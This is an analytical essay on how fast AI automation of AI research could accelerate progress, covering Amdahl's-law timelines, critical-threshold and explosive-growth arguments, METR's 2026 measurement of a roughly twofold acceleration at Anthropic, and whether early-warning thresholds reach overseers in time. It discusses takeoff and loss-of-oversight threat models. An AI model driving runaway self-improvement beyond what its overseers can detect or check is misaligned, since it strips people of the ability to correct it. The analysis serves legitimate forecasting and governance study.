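Amdahl's law gives the speedup for any automated share of the work, but a timeline also requires an assumption about how quickly that share grows. Suppose AI does its part 100 times as fast as people. Each quarter, it could take over another ten percentage points of the work (a steady timeline) or half of whatever people still do (a halving timeline).

| Quarter | Steady: share automated | Steady: speedup | Halving: share automated | Halving: speedup |
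|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.1 | 50% | 2 |
| 2 | 20% | 1.2 | 75% | 4 |
| 3 | 30% | 1.4 | 87.5% | 7 |
| 4 | 40% | 1.7 | 93.8% | 14 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.0 | 96.9% | 24 |
| 6 | 60% | 2.5 | 98.4% | 39 |
| 7 | 70% | 3.3 | 99.2% | 56 |
| 8 | 80% | 4.8 | 99.6% | 72 |
| 9 | 90% | 9.2 | 99.8% | 84 |
| 10 | 100% | 100 | 99.9% | 91 |

In the steady timeline, the speedup takes more than two years to reach 9 and then goes from 9 to 100 in one quarter. In the halving timeline, it at most doubles in any quarter and levels off just below 100, and AI never takes over the last of the work. Someone who knew only that AI research would end up about 100 times faster could not tell which timeline to expect.

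Even in the steady timeline, the speedup never literally jumps. Halfway through the last quarter, with 95% of the work automated, it is 17-fold. Nine days before the end it is 50-fold, and by the end it has doubled to 100-fold. People inside the company would probably still call the change sudden.

The abruptness therefore depends on how the last human share disappears, which Amdahl's law does not determine. Tadepalli's estimates support something close to the halving timeline. They imply that the human share will fall by about 47% a quarter if AI's time horizon keeps growing at its recent pace. But this percentage is constant because Tadepalli assumes that task lengths follow a Pareto distribution, in which tasks get rarer with length at a steady rate but never run out. Under this assumption, some research work always consists of tasks too long for AI, however long it can work.

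A different assumption gives the steady timeline. Suppose tasks of one to two hours make up as much research work as tasks of two to four hours, and so on for ten doublings, up to a maximum of about 1,000 hours, or half a working year. Each doubling of the time horizon then automates another ten percentage points of the work, and the tenth automates the rest. The time horizon grows just as smoothly under both assumptions. They differ in how much research work consists of tasks that take people weeks or months, and Tadepalli's data include no tasks that long.

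Models in which automation proceeds gradually also differ on how much it would speed up progress. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) extends recent rates of growth in computing power and algorithmic progress. In most of its simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035, and this does not require AI to automate coding completely or to choose research directions better than any person. The economists Jones and Tonetti modelled the whole economy and found that growth would accelerate very slowly even after machines had taken over most tasks, because the tasks still done by people would improve slowly and hold back the rest. AI research could avoid this slow acceleration only if its remaining human tasks disappeared much faster than those in the wider economy, or if abundant AI work could make up for them more easily.

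### Whether the last tasks fall together

AI might take over the last few tasks at about the same time because they depend on the same ability. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, AI can now often do very large software projects when the results can be checked easily and with few resources, especially if the work needs no new ideas. As AI takes over such projects, people are left with work that is hard to check or needs new ideas. Choosing a research direction, noticing that an impressive result is an artefact and deciding when to abandon a project all need research judgement, even if a catalogue lists them as separate tasks. If AI lacks only that judgement, one advance could automate them together.

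Long-term memory could be another missing skill of this kind. An AI that forgets what it learned on a project last month is at a disadvantage in any task that lasts months, such as managing a team or following up a puzzling result. Giving AI long-term memory could make it possible to automate many of these tasks at once, but it would hardly affect scores on a benchmark of tasks that take a few hours.

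There are also reasons to expect AI to automate the tasks one at a time. Judgement and memory can both improve gradually. For example, an AI that keeps good notes can manage somewhat longer projects than one that doesn't. Tasks that are hard to check are also hard to train for. If a company finds out only a year later whether a research direction was any good, it will gather examples slowly, and AI will probably be slow to get better at choosing directions. However, if judgement learned on quick experiments carries over to long ones, AI could skip the slow training. Chan and colleagues note that there is no empirical data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate, or on how much they would slow progress.

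AI might also lack a skill that nobody notices is missing until after automation seems complete. A commenter on *Full automation of AI R&D probably yields a large speed up* imagined AI that could do all the research needed to build language models but learned new ideas more slowly than people do. Progress would speed up while fairly straightforward discoveries remained, then return to roughly its old pace because of the slow learning. Automation would have seemed complete because nobody had counted learning new ideas among the tasks AI needed to take over.

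### The critical-threshold argument

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more general case for sudden change in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a smooth trend in some underlying quantity doesn't guarantee tame results. Their main example is a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads on average to slightly less than one more, and runs away if it leads to slightly more than one. The physical process in the uranium is the same in both cases, but if a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons, then after 1,000 generations there will almost certainly be none left with a multiplication factor of 0.99, and about 21 million with a factor of 1.01.

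Yudkowsky and Soares think intelligence has at least one such threshold because of how humans differ from chimpanzees. The two brains have much the same parts, and the main anatomical difference is that ours is three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, but only humans have been to the Moon. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know what made the difference. It could have been language, or several abilities that all had to be good enough before any of them became useful. In AI, the missing ability might be long-term memory, or the ability to build better AI.

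The comparison with chimpanzees is weaker than it looks. As *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out, evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and favoured intelligence only indirectly and occasionally. The sudden gain in human abilities may reflect a period when evolution happened to select for them strongly. AI companies constantly try to make their systems more capable, so they are more likely to find the intermediate steps. But they can only find steps that exist, and the comparison still shows that a fairly small change to a brain can make a very large difference to its abilities.

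Yudkowsky and Soares can't say where the thresholds are, so no smooth record of progress could count against their argument. That makes it more a reason for caution than a forecast, and they use it that way. They expect superhuman AI to be disastrous whether it arrives quickly or slowly, and they cite thresholds to explain why people shouldn't wait to act until AI beats everyone at everything.

Automated research closely resembles a chain reaction in that progress accelerates by itself once the feedback from better AI to faster research is strong enough. But crossing that threshold would not necessarily cause an abrupt change. A chain reaction runs away quickly because each generation of neutrons lasts a tiny fraction of a second. If one turn of the AI loop took three months, and each turn brought 1% more improvement than the last, the improvement per turn would be only 8% larger after two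 years, too small a difference to measure reliably. For the change to be abrupt, the feedback would have to rise suddenly to well past the threshold, or the turns would have to become much shorter.

### Ord's result on explosive growth

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord studied the effect of shorter turns. He calls the length of a turn the generation time, which runs from when an AI does research to when the resulting better AI does research.

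Ord starts with models that treat progress as continuous. Let A be AI's capability. If A grows in proportion to itself, so that dA/dt = kA, growth is exponential. Economists often generalise this to dA/dt = kA^r, where r is simply an exponent and not the returns to research effort discussed earlier. With any r above 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date, and its graph has a vertical asymptote. Growth in these models therefore seems to be either exponential at most or headed for infinity. Ord's counterexample is

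dA/dt = A log A

Its solution is A₀^(e^t), where A₀ is the starting value. This outpaces every exponential, but A is finite at every date. The table compares it with two other equations. All three start at A = 10 and grow equally fast at first. The unit of time is arbitrary.

| Growth | A at time 1 | A at time 2 | A at time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (proportional to A) | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
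| Proportional to A log A | about 520 | about 24 million | about 10²⁰ |
| Proportional to A² | Infinite from time 0.43 | – | – |

To find out whether a growth equation dA/dt = f(A) has an asymptote, we add up the time that each small gain takes:

time to reach infinity = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

When f(A) is A², later gains take so little time that A reaches infinity in a finite time. When f(A) is A log A, the total time grows without limit, so A never reaches infinity. Ord thinks the second equation could describe a real workforce of A automated researchers if they learned a little from one another, so that each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number. But he acknowledges that diminishing returns could easily prevent this growth, so it is a narrow special case among continuous models.

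Growth that is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity by any date stops being a special case once the model accounts for the time each turn takes. If every turn takes at least a week, only finitely many turns fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount, so A can't reach infinity by any date, however large the gains. A vertical asymptote requires the length of a turn to shrink towards zero quickly enough that infinitely many turns fit into a finite time. If the first turn takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many turns fit into four years, and A would go to infinity even if every turn added the same amount. Turns that last one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on don't shrink quickly enough, because their total length has no limit.

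Nobody expects the generation time to reach zero. Ord considers it plausible that progress would start as exponential growth at human speed, accelerate as generations got shorter, and settle into much faster exponential growth once they could get no shorter. It would later level off as AI approached some limit on capability.

In this picture, an abrupt change could come from a sudden drop in the generation time when research stops depending on human work. Training runs make such a drop less likely. Take the earlier example of a company that spends six months on research for each model and three months on training it. In the steady timeline, the research speedup rises from 9 times to 100 times in the last quarter. This cuts the research for each model from about 20 days to 2, but it shortens the whole generation only from about 3.7 months to 3.1. The company would gain little from shortening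 generations further. It could instead do far more research in each one, so the jump in research speed would mainly produce a larger improvement from one model to the next.

Ord also shows that we can learn little from measurements over a short period about whether an asymptote lies ahead. If AI's capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, that would be faster than exponential, but continuing the pattern would never produce an asymptote. Whether there is one depends on the whole future course of the feedback, including how short each cycle can become. The process could be dangerous even without an asymptote. If AI sped up progress tenfold, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of change.

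### Whether a benchmark curve would show the change

Most benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites one-year gains of 49 percentage points on a test of graduate-level science and 67 on a test of software engineering. A model that already scores 90% can gain only ten more points, however much better it gets. A single benchmark's curve is therefore likely to flatten just when progress speeds up.

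*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gets around this by combining 38 benchmarks into one scale, using models that have taken several of them. The paper tests in simulations whether the scale can reveal an acceleration. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But when the simulated progress had no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average. The paper suggests using the method to flag possible accelerations for closer study.

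On real data, the method detected a 1.95-fold increase in the pace of progress around April 2024. A forecast made that September from the earlier trend would have only slightly underestimated the next year's progress. So even an acceleration this large can be easy to miss for a year. The curve also can't show the cause. The paper attributes the faster progress after September 2024 largely to reasoning models, and people were still doing nearly all AI research at the time.

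The choice of scale can make the same progress look smooth or explosive. If an AI's success rate at each step rises from 99% to 99.9%, a graph of accuracy rises by less than one point, but the AI works ten times as long between mistakes. Ord makes a similar point about METR's time horizon, which could in principle go to infinity when AI became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR uses, even if it still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning. A sharp upward turn in time horizons therefore wouldn't show that AI had acquired the last skill it needs for research, and AI could acquire that skill without such a turn.

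Gaps between releases distort the curve further, because outsiders can test only the models that companies let them use. If a company's progress became ten times faster the day after a release, and its next release came four months later, the new model would contain more than three years of progress at the old pace. On a public graph, this jump in pace would look like a jump in capability, but a steep, continuous acceleration over the same four months could look much the same.

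Larger accelerations would not be much easier to catch in time. In the simulations, the method took about as long to detect an eightfold acceleration as a twofold one. At eight times the old pace, AI would make another 16 to 24 months' worth of progress during a two-to-three-month wait for the data.

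## What measurements inside AI companies show about partial automation

AI companies have already automated part of their research, so their internal records can be used to test the claim that partial automation speeds up progress only modestly. METR did the most detailed outside assessment of such records, at Anthropic, and found that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. People were still leading most of the research at the time.

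### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The team also saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models themselves. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that the team placed unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones by using the date when most employees could start using each model.

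The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the old rate on well-specified tasks, but a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team. Brinsa reports that METR also calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from one of Anthropic's own leading indicators.

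The result depends a good deal on the method of analysis. Other reasonable methods gave accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for that lower figure. One is that 1.9 is too high because Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress. The other is that other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case 1.9 may be the better estimate.

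Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that scores jumped once, with Anthropic's large Mythos model, and otherwise kept rising at the old rate. A single jump from training a bigger model would be little evidence that research had sped up. The scores of unreleased models count against a jump alone. But dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. The graph includes too few models to tell these two explanations apart.

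Readers can't check much of the rest. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR wrote that the company removed more than half of the evidence that had most informed the team's conclusions. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it removed this material because it could help other AI developers go faster. That is plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement for the quantities that would best distinguish the rival views of takeoff.

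### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9, the progress multiplier is about 1.7. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025. However, EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

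Reasoning models are one possible explanation for the speedup. After METR's report came out, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores had shown a very similar speedup a year earlier. Their rate of improvement roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, and stayed about constant afterwards. Nobody credited coding agents with that speedup, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic's scores showed no speedup in 2024, but showed one of about the same size in late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, and Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale training for reasoning later than OpenAI did.

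This would also explain why the acceleration shrinks to 1.4 when METR includes everyone's models, since much of the industry had already sped up before October 2025. OpenAI's one-off technical gain didn't wear off, which weakens a natural argument for AI's role, that such a gain should have worn off by now.

The timing of automation at Anthropic supports the same conclusion, at least for the early months. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led under 1% of the company's AI R&D in February 2026 and 26% in August. The acceleration began in October 2025, so research led by AI can't have caused much of it in those early months. AI that helped people with their own research might have, and so might something unrelated to AI assistance.

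METR's 80% refers to what was sustaining the faster pace in October 2026, so the cause could have been different a year earlier. The shape of the curve would help to settle this. A delayed gain from reasoning models should bend the curve once, whereas a growing contribution from AI should keep bending it upwards as AI takes on more of the work. The published scores cover only a year since the break, which is too short to tell.

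### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out how much faster. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Cotra measures progress in effective compute, as Davidson did. AI assistance doesn't bring more chips, so software has to supply all of the extra progress. If software normally provides a share w of progress, multiplying the overall pace by m requires

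software speedup = 1 + (m − 1)/w

If software normally provides half of progress, it has to improve 3 times as fast as usual to double the overall pace. If it provides two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra also estimated about 2.5 to 3, then widened the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain. This calculation assumes that a point on the capability index always represents the same percentage gain in effective compute.

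Next, Cotra assumed that labour and experiment compute matter equally and can partly replace each other, so that the pace of software progress is proportional to the square root of each. If experiment compute grows as usual, making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast requires a labour uplift of 4 to 9, the square of the speedup. Kwa's simpler calculation gave a slightly lower uplift, about 3.5 for doubling progress, because it treats all computing power as one input instead of separating training from experiments.

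The square root is the most questionable assumption. If labour and experiment compute replace each other less easily, with σ at 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double research effort, so no labour uplift would make software progress 3 times as fast. However, AI that catches bugs before they spoil an experiment saves compute as well as time, so a smaller uplift would be enough. Faster growth in experiment compute, which is different from the growth in training compute that METR ruled out, would also reduce the uplift needed.

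Finally, faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, companies offset this by hiring more people and buying more chips. They still do both at roughly the old rates, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold progress at its new pace. Cotra estimated that after several months at that pace, the necessary uplift might be about 10, though it could be substantially more or less.

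We can check that step with the equation for research progress used by Chan and colleagues. Suppose software efficiency normally doubles every six months but has improved 2.5 times as fast for the last six months. It has then doubled 2.5 times instead of once, which puts it 1.5 doublings ahead. If r is 1.4, each extra doubling multiplies the labour needed to sustain the same pace by 2^(1/1.4), or about 1.64, so 1.5 doublings multiply it by about 2.1. This raises the range of 4 to 9 to about 8 to 19, so a figure of 10 is not exaggerated if the earlier steps are right.

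Cotra compares a tenfold uplift in this sense to working in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside, so that researchers think, read, talk and type ten times as fast. This is a bigger gain than having ten assistants, because ten people generally can't do ten times as much valuable work in an hour as one person can. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

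Small changes in METR's estimate change the answer a lot because one step in the calculation squares its input. The table repeats the calculation without the last step for several of METR's estimates. It assumes that AI causes 80% of the extra speed and that software normally provides between half and two-thirds of progress.

| Measured acceleration | Part due to AI (progress multiplier) | Software speedup needed | Labour uplift needed |
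|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest across methods) | 1.1 | 1.1–1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.3 | 1.5–1.6 | 2.2–2.7 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.7 | 2.1–2.4 | 4.3–6.0 |
| 2.9 (highest across methods) | 2.5 | 3.3–4.0 | 11–16 |

The same company data are therefore consistent with researchers being hardly faster than before or more than ten times as fast. If ideas are getting harder to find, every figure in the last column would be higher, but the range would not be narrower.

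### What researchers say about their own speed

Cotra noticed that an uplift of 10 is surprisingly close to the roughly 12 that Anthropic's staff informally reported. This is weak support for the figure of 10, because the reports came from internal Slack polls and EconoTimes describes 12 as the highest of the estimates. METR gave the polls limited weight because people had answered them without much thought.

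METR has particular reason to be careful here because developers in its 2025 trial misjudged how AI affected their speed. Feedbagel's *METR Adjusts Developer Productivity Experiment Design Due to Unreliable AI Impact Data* recounts that these experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer to finish their tasks when they could use AI. Afterwards, they believed AI had cut their time by about 20%, so they were off by a factor of about 1.5.

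Those tools are long out of date, so the slowdown doesn't show how much AI helps a researcher in late 2026. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 to get a newer figure, but concluded that the data gave an unreliable signal. By then many developers refused to work without AI. Such an experiment needs people to do some tasks unaided, and if they hold back the tasks for which they most want AI, it misses AI's largest benefits. As AI becomes more useful, randomised trials of it become harder to run, and researchers have to fall back on surveys.

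The surveys also have problems. When METR (2026) introduced a survey of AI use, it wrote that the most severe problem is that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. The survey asked separately about speed and about the value of what people produced, which can differ widely. Someone who uses AI to write 20 small plotting scripts in an afternoon has saved days compared with writing them by hand, but might have written only two of them without AI. In May, METR (2026) also reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that an earlier model posed little risk of automating research. The reviewers objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

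People have often doubted such reports. In one Anthropic system card (the document a company publishes about a new model), heavy users reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. In a comment on the card, wunan cited the trial as a reason not to believe these figures. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a fourfold uplift at Anthropic very unlikely. It used a strict definition, under which a fourfold uplift means that the company would be indifferent between having AI and having technical staff who did four hours of work every hour.

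But the trial does not show that 12 is far off. If staff overestimated their speed by the same factor of 1.5 as in the trial, the true figure would still be 8. Sceptical forecasts have not done well either. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected an acceleration factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

### A speedup too large for the automated share

Anthropic's automation figure seems too low for an uplift anywhere near tenfold. Claude led 26% of the company's R&D in August. If that were the automated share in Amdahl's law, and Claude did its part instantly, research would go at most 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. By Kwa's weights, that would make AI progress as a whole only about 1.2 times as fast. AI would have to do at least 90% of the work for a tenfold uplift.

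Even if tasks substitute for one another more easily, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.61, automating 26% of them could raise research capacity at most 2.2-fold in Tadepalli's model. A tenfold rise would require AI to do at least 59% of the tasks.

The most likely explanation is that AI also speeds up the research that people lead. An engineer who designs an experiment, has an agent write the code and then studies the results with an AI's help may still count as leading that work. Suppose Claude does its 26% a hundred times as fast as people would. People would then have to do the other 74% about 3 times as fast as before for an overall uplift of 4, and nearly 8 times as fast for an uplift of 10. A threefold gain seems possible where most of the work is code, but an eightfold gain is much harder to believe because it would have to include meetings, planning and waiting for decisions.

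The share may also measure something other than p in Amdahl's law, which is the fraction of the original time spent on tasks AI now does. Suppose a project used to need 80 hours of coding and 20 of judgement, and AI now does the coding in an hour. The coding made up 80% of the original hours but makes up under 5% of the current ones, so a count based on current work could understate p. It could also overstate p if Claude is leading experiments that nobody would have bothered to run before. Anthropic's figure comes from its own models' ratings and includes work that Claude led under human supervision. Excluding supervised work, the automated share was probably below 26%.

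Code output gives some evidence on how rigid the ratio of coding to other work is in research. If the ratio were fixed and researchers used to spend half their time on each, making coding instant would only let them double the other work. They would then need only twice as much code, as a commenter on Kwa's note pointed out.

But Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code. Either much of the extra code was longer or less useful than before, or researchers were using code that was now easy to produce to replace some of their other work, or probably both. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

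Finally, the estimated speedup may be too high. If the true acceleration is 1.4, the labour uplift before allowing for harder ideas is only 2.2 to 2.7, and people would need to do their 74% of the work between 1.6 and 2 times as fast, which is plausible. The automation figures therefore fit the low end of METR's range best, although they don't exclude the middle.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so this success rate doesn't measure the share of all research that is automated. Across kinds of work, the rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

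A success rate of 46% may save less time than it seems to. If a task would take a researcher three hours, instructing an agent and checking its work takes 40 minutes, and the researcher has to redo every failure from scratch, the average task takes about 2 hours 17 minutes, a speedup of 1.3. At a success rate of 90%, the average would fall to 58 minutes, a speedup of 3.1. Nearly doubling the success rate therefore nearly triples the time saved. If agents steadily become more reliable, labour uplift could rise rapidly even while people remain in charge of every project.

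Reliability has risen quickly on other measures too. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. In a recurring test of how much a model can speed up training code, the speedup rose from about 3x with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52x with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Few research tasks have a target as clear as a program's running time, so this result is closer to an upper limit on how much AI can help a researcher than to a typical case.

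### The jump, the climb and the bottleneck

If METR's main estimate is right, it refutes the simplest version of the sudden view, in which AI hardly affects the pace of progress until it can do everything. Anthropic reached a progress multiplier of 1.7 while AI still could not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. But a large jump could still come later. Greenblatt's best guess was that full automation would make progress in algorithms about 20 times as fast. If AI has already made it 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast, as the main estimate implies, an eightfold to tenfold speedup remains. The data can't show whether that would come in a week or over several years.

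The gradual view fits the data better, because it predicts a substantial speedup while people are still doing much of the work. There is less evidence for its other prediction, that the speedup will keep growing. Published estimates of Anthropic's acceleration rose from at least 1.5 to 1.7 and then 1.9 within a couple of months, but Mowshowitz attributes the last increase to including newer internal models. The figures are successive estimates of one trend, so they don't show that the pace is rising. The growth in Claude's share of the work, from under 1% to 26% in six months, is better evidence that the speedup is growing. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated that growth to near-full automation by the end of 2027.

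Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to research. dprkay reads METR's graph as showing that Anthropic's scores have been rising by about 29 points a year. If the tenfold labour uplift in Cotra's high estimate built up over those 29 points, each point made researchers about 8% more productive. That is close to the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues estimated, and well short of the 15% they calculated self-sustaining acceleration would require. The two estimates may use indexes with slightly different scales, and the gain per point could be rising. Still, even Cotra's high estimate does not imply that the acceleration was already self-sustaining in October 2026.

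METR's main estimate, that AI has more than doubled the pace of software progress, is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage of experiments. If extra labour were useless without extra chips, AI could not have produced this speedup by making researchers faster. An acceleration of 1.4 would be almost no evidence against such a shortage, because software could improve one and a half times as fast even under a fairly tight limit on experiments. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details.

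The evidence fits Narayanan's version of the bottleneck view better. He expects people to keep connecting and directing tasks, and at Anthropic people still did most of that work in August. METR's measurements also cover well-specified tasks, the kind he expects AI to take over. His view would be hard to defend if Claude kept taking on a larger share of the work that nobody has managed to specify. Researchers at Anthropic did tell METR that they were seeing "signs of life" in AI's ability to contribute on its own to the most important parts of training.

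## Whether the stages before full automation would give usable warning

Anthropic's models began to improve faster while people still led most of its research, so partial automation can affect the pace of progress well before full automation. This gives usable warning only if someone detects the faster progress, works out whether AI caused it, and gets the evidence in time to people with the power to act. Each of these steps proved difficult in 2026.

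### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for measured AI-driven acceleration, at which it has said it will take further precautions. The version in force since July 2026, as Cotra describes it, has two conditions. Anthropic must see its capabilities improving, or expect them to improve, twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to AI R&D. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than faster growth in computing power or some other input, explains the doubling.

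Anthropic published its first assessment under this definition on 14 August, in its *Risk Report* (2026). According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* reports that in a private version read by METR, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a twofold speedup. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

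Anthropic's official position then changed within eight days. On 2 November, Yang Liang (2026) of the Chinese news site DoNews reported, Anthropic added to the prospectus for its share sale that it might soon reach the threshold, although it had not found that any current model exceeded it. Three days later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July had posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold already. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic amended the prospectus again to state that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, the company had written that this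 model did not itself meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

The two November statements are compatible because the definition lets Anthropic act on what it expects. This is useful in a warning because a doubling has to last for months before anyone can measure it. But it also makes the verdict depend on internal forecasts that outsiders can't check.

Anthropic's February risk report argued that the company's models posed very little risk of automating R&D in any domain. METR objected in May that AI might speed up research substantially before automating all of it, and that this could also be dangerous. Under the report's argument, which considered only full automation, every earlier stage would count as safe, and there would be no warning until AI took over the last task. The July definition avoids this mistake because it counts acceleration regardless of how much of the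 work people still do.

METR agreed with the February conclusion, though it objected to the survey of 16 staff that was Anthropic's main evidence. It relied instead on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated an important field. The absence of reports is reassuring only if the public can use the model. If a company keeps a model for its own researchers, there will be no public reports whether or not it has automated an important field.

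### Applying the four tests

Anthropic's progress had very probably sped up, but the data did not show whether the pace had doubled. METR's main estimate was a 1.9-fold speedup, with wide error bars. METR compared the recent pace with Anthropic's overall pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the threshold refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much. If Anthropic's fastest earlier stretch was 20% faster than its overall pace in that period, the speedup falls to about 1.6-fold.

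Even so, Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Much of the difference between this view and "not yet" is about how much evidence to require. Because the error bars are so wide, a rule that requires confidence in a doubling will take effect long after a rule that requires only a fair chance of one. The second rule makes more sense for an early warning.

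Anthropic's definition requires only that AI be a plausible cause of the acceleration. A stricter test would probably be useless at this stage, because METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration is subjective, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* reports that one Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. It is also somewhat unclear whether the definition requires AI alone to double the pace. If AI causes 80% of the extra speed, it doubles progress by itself only when overall progress reaches 2.25 times the earlier pace, since 80% of the extra 1.25 is 1. METR's main estimate is well below 2.25.

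Outsiders saw the evidence late and in pieces. Anthropic had its private estimate by August, and METR gained access that month, but the public learned only in November that the company might have crossed the threshold in July. The clearest notice came in documents for investors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request an external review of the risk report, but had not done so when Mowshowitz discussed it in *Anthropic Risk Report*. After METR's assessment came out, Mowshowitz endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena the company so that legislators could see the evidence missing from the public version.

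Anthropic's announcement also came late, on 10 November, nearly four months after 15 July. At twice the old pace, that delay covers about eight months' worth of progress. If Todd's extrapolation to near-full automation by the end of 2027 is right, it also used up more than a fifth of the time between the possible crossing in July and near-full automation.

Whether the remaining time is enough depends on what people want to do with it. A company can restrict access to a model within days, or postpone a training run. Legal and institutional safeguards can take years, so Chan and colleagues argue that governments have to prepare them in advance and activate them when the evidence arrives. Even existing safeguards can fail without anyone noticing. A commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic had just disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers,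 the automatic filters that screen for dangerous chemical and biological uses.

### How well forecasters saw it coming

A late signal does less harm if people already expect what it shows. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions). They estimated the chance that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

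Neither group in the study expected to learn much if AI beat people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, because many of them already expected this by 2027. If AI beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median probability of a threefold acceleration would rise to 18%, and the experts' to only 20.5%. METR concluded that success at such projects would settle most of the disagreement between the groups, which seems right, but it would hardly be a warning to the experts. Most experts would, however, expect a threefold acceleration if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers.

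By the time specialists agree that AI can replace researchers, full automation will be close or will already have happened. Earlier signs are more ambiguous and convince fewer people. A government that waits for agreement would therefore lose most of its lead time.

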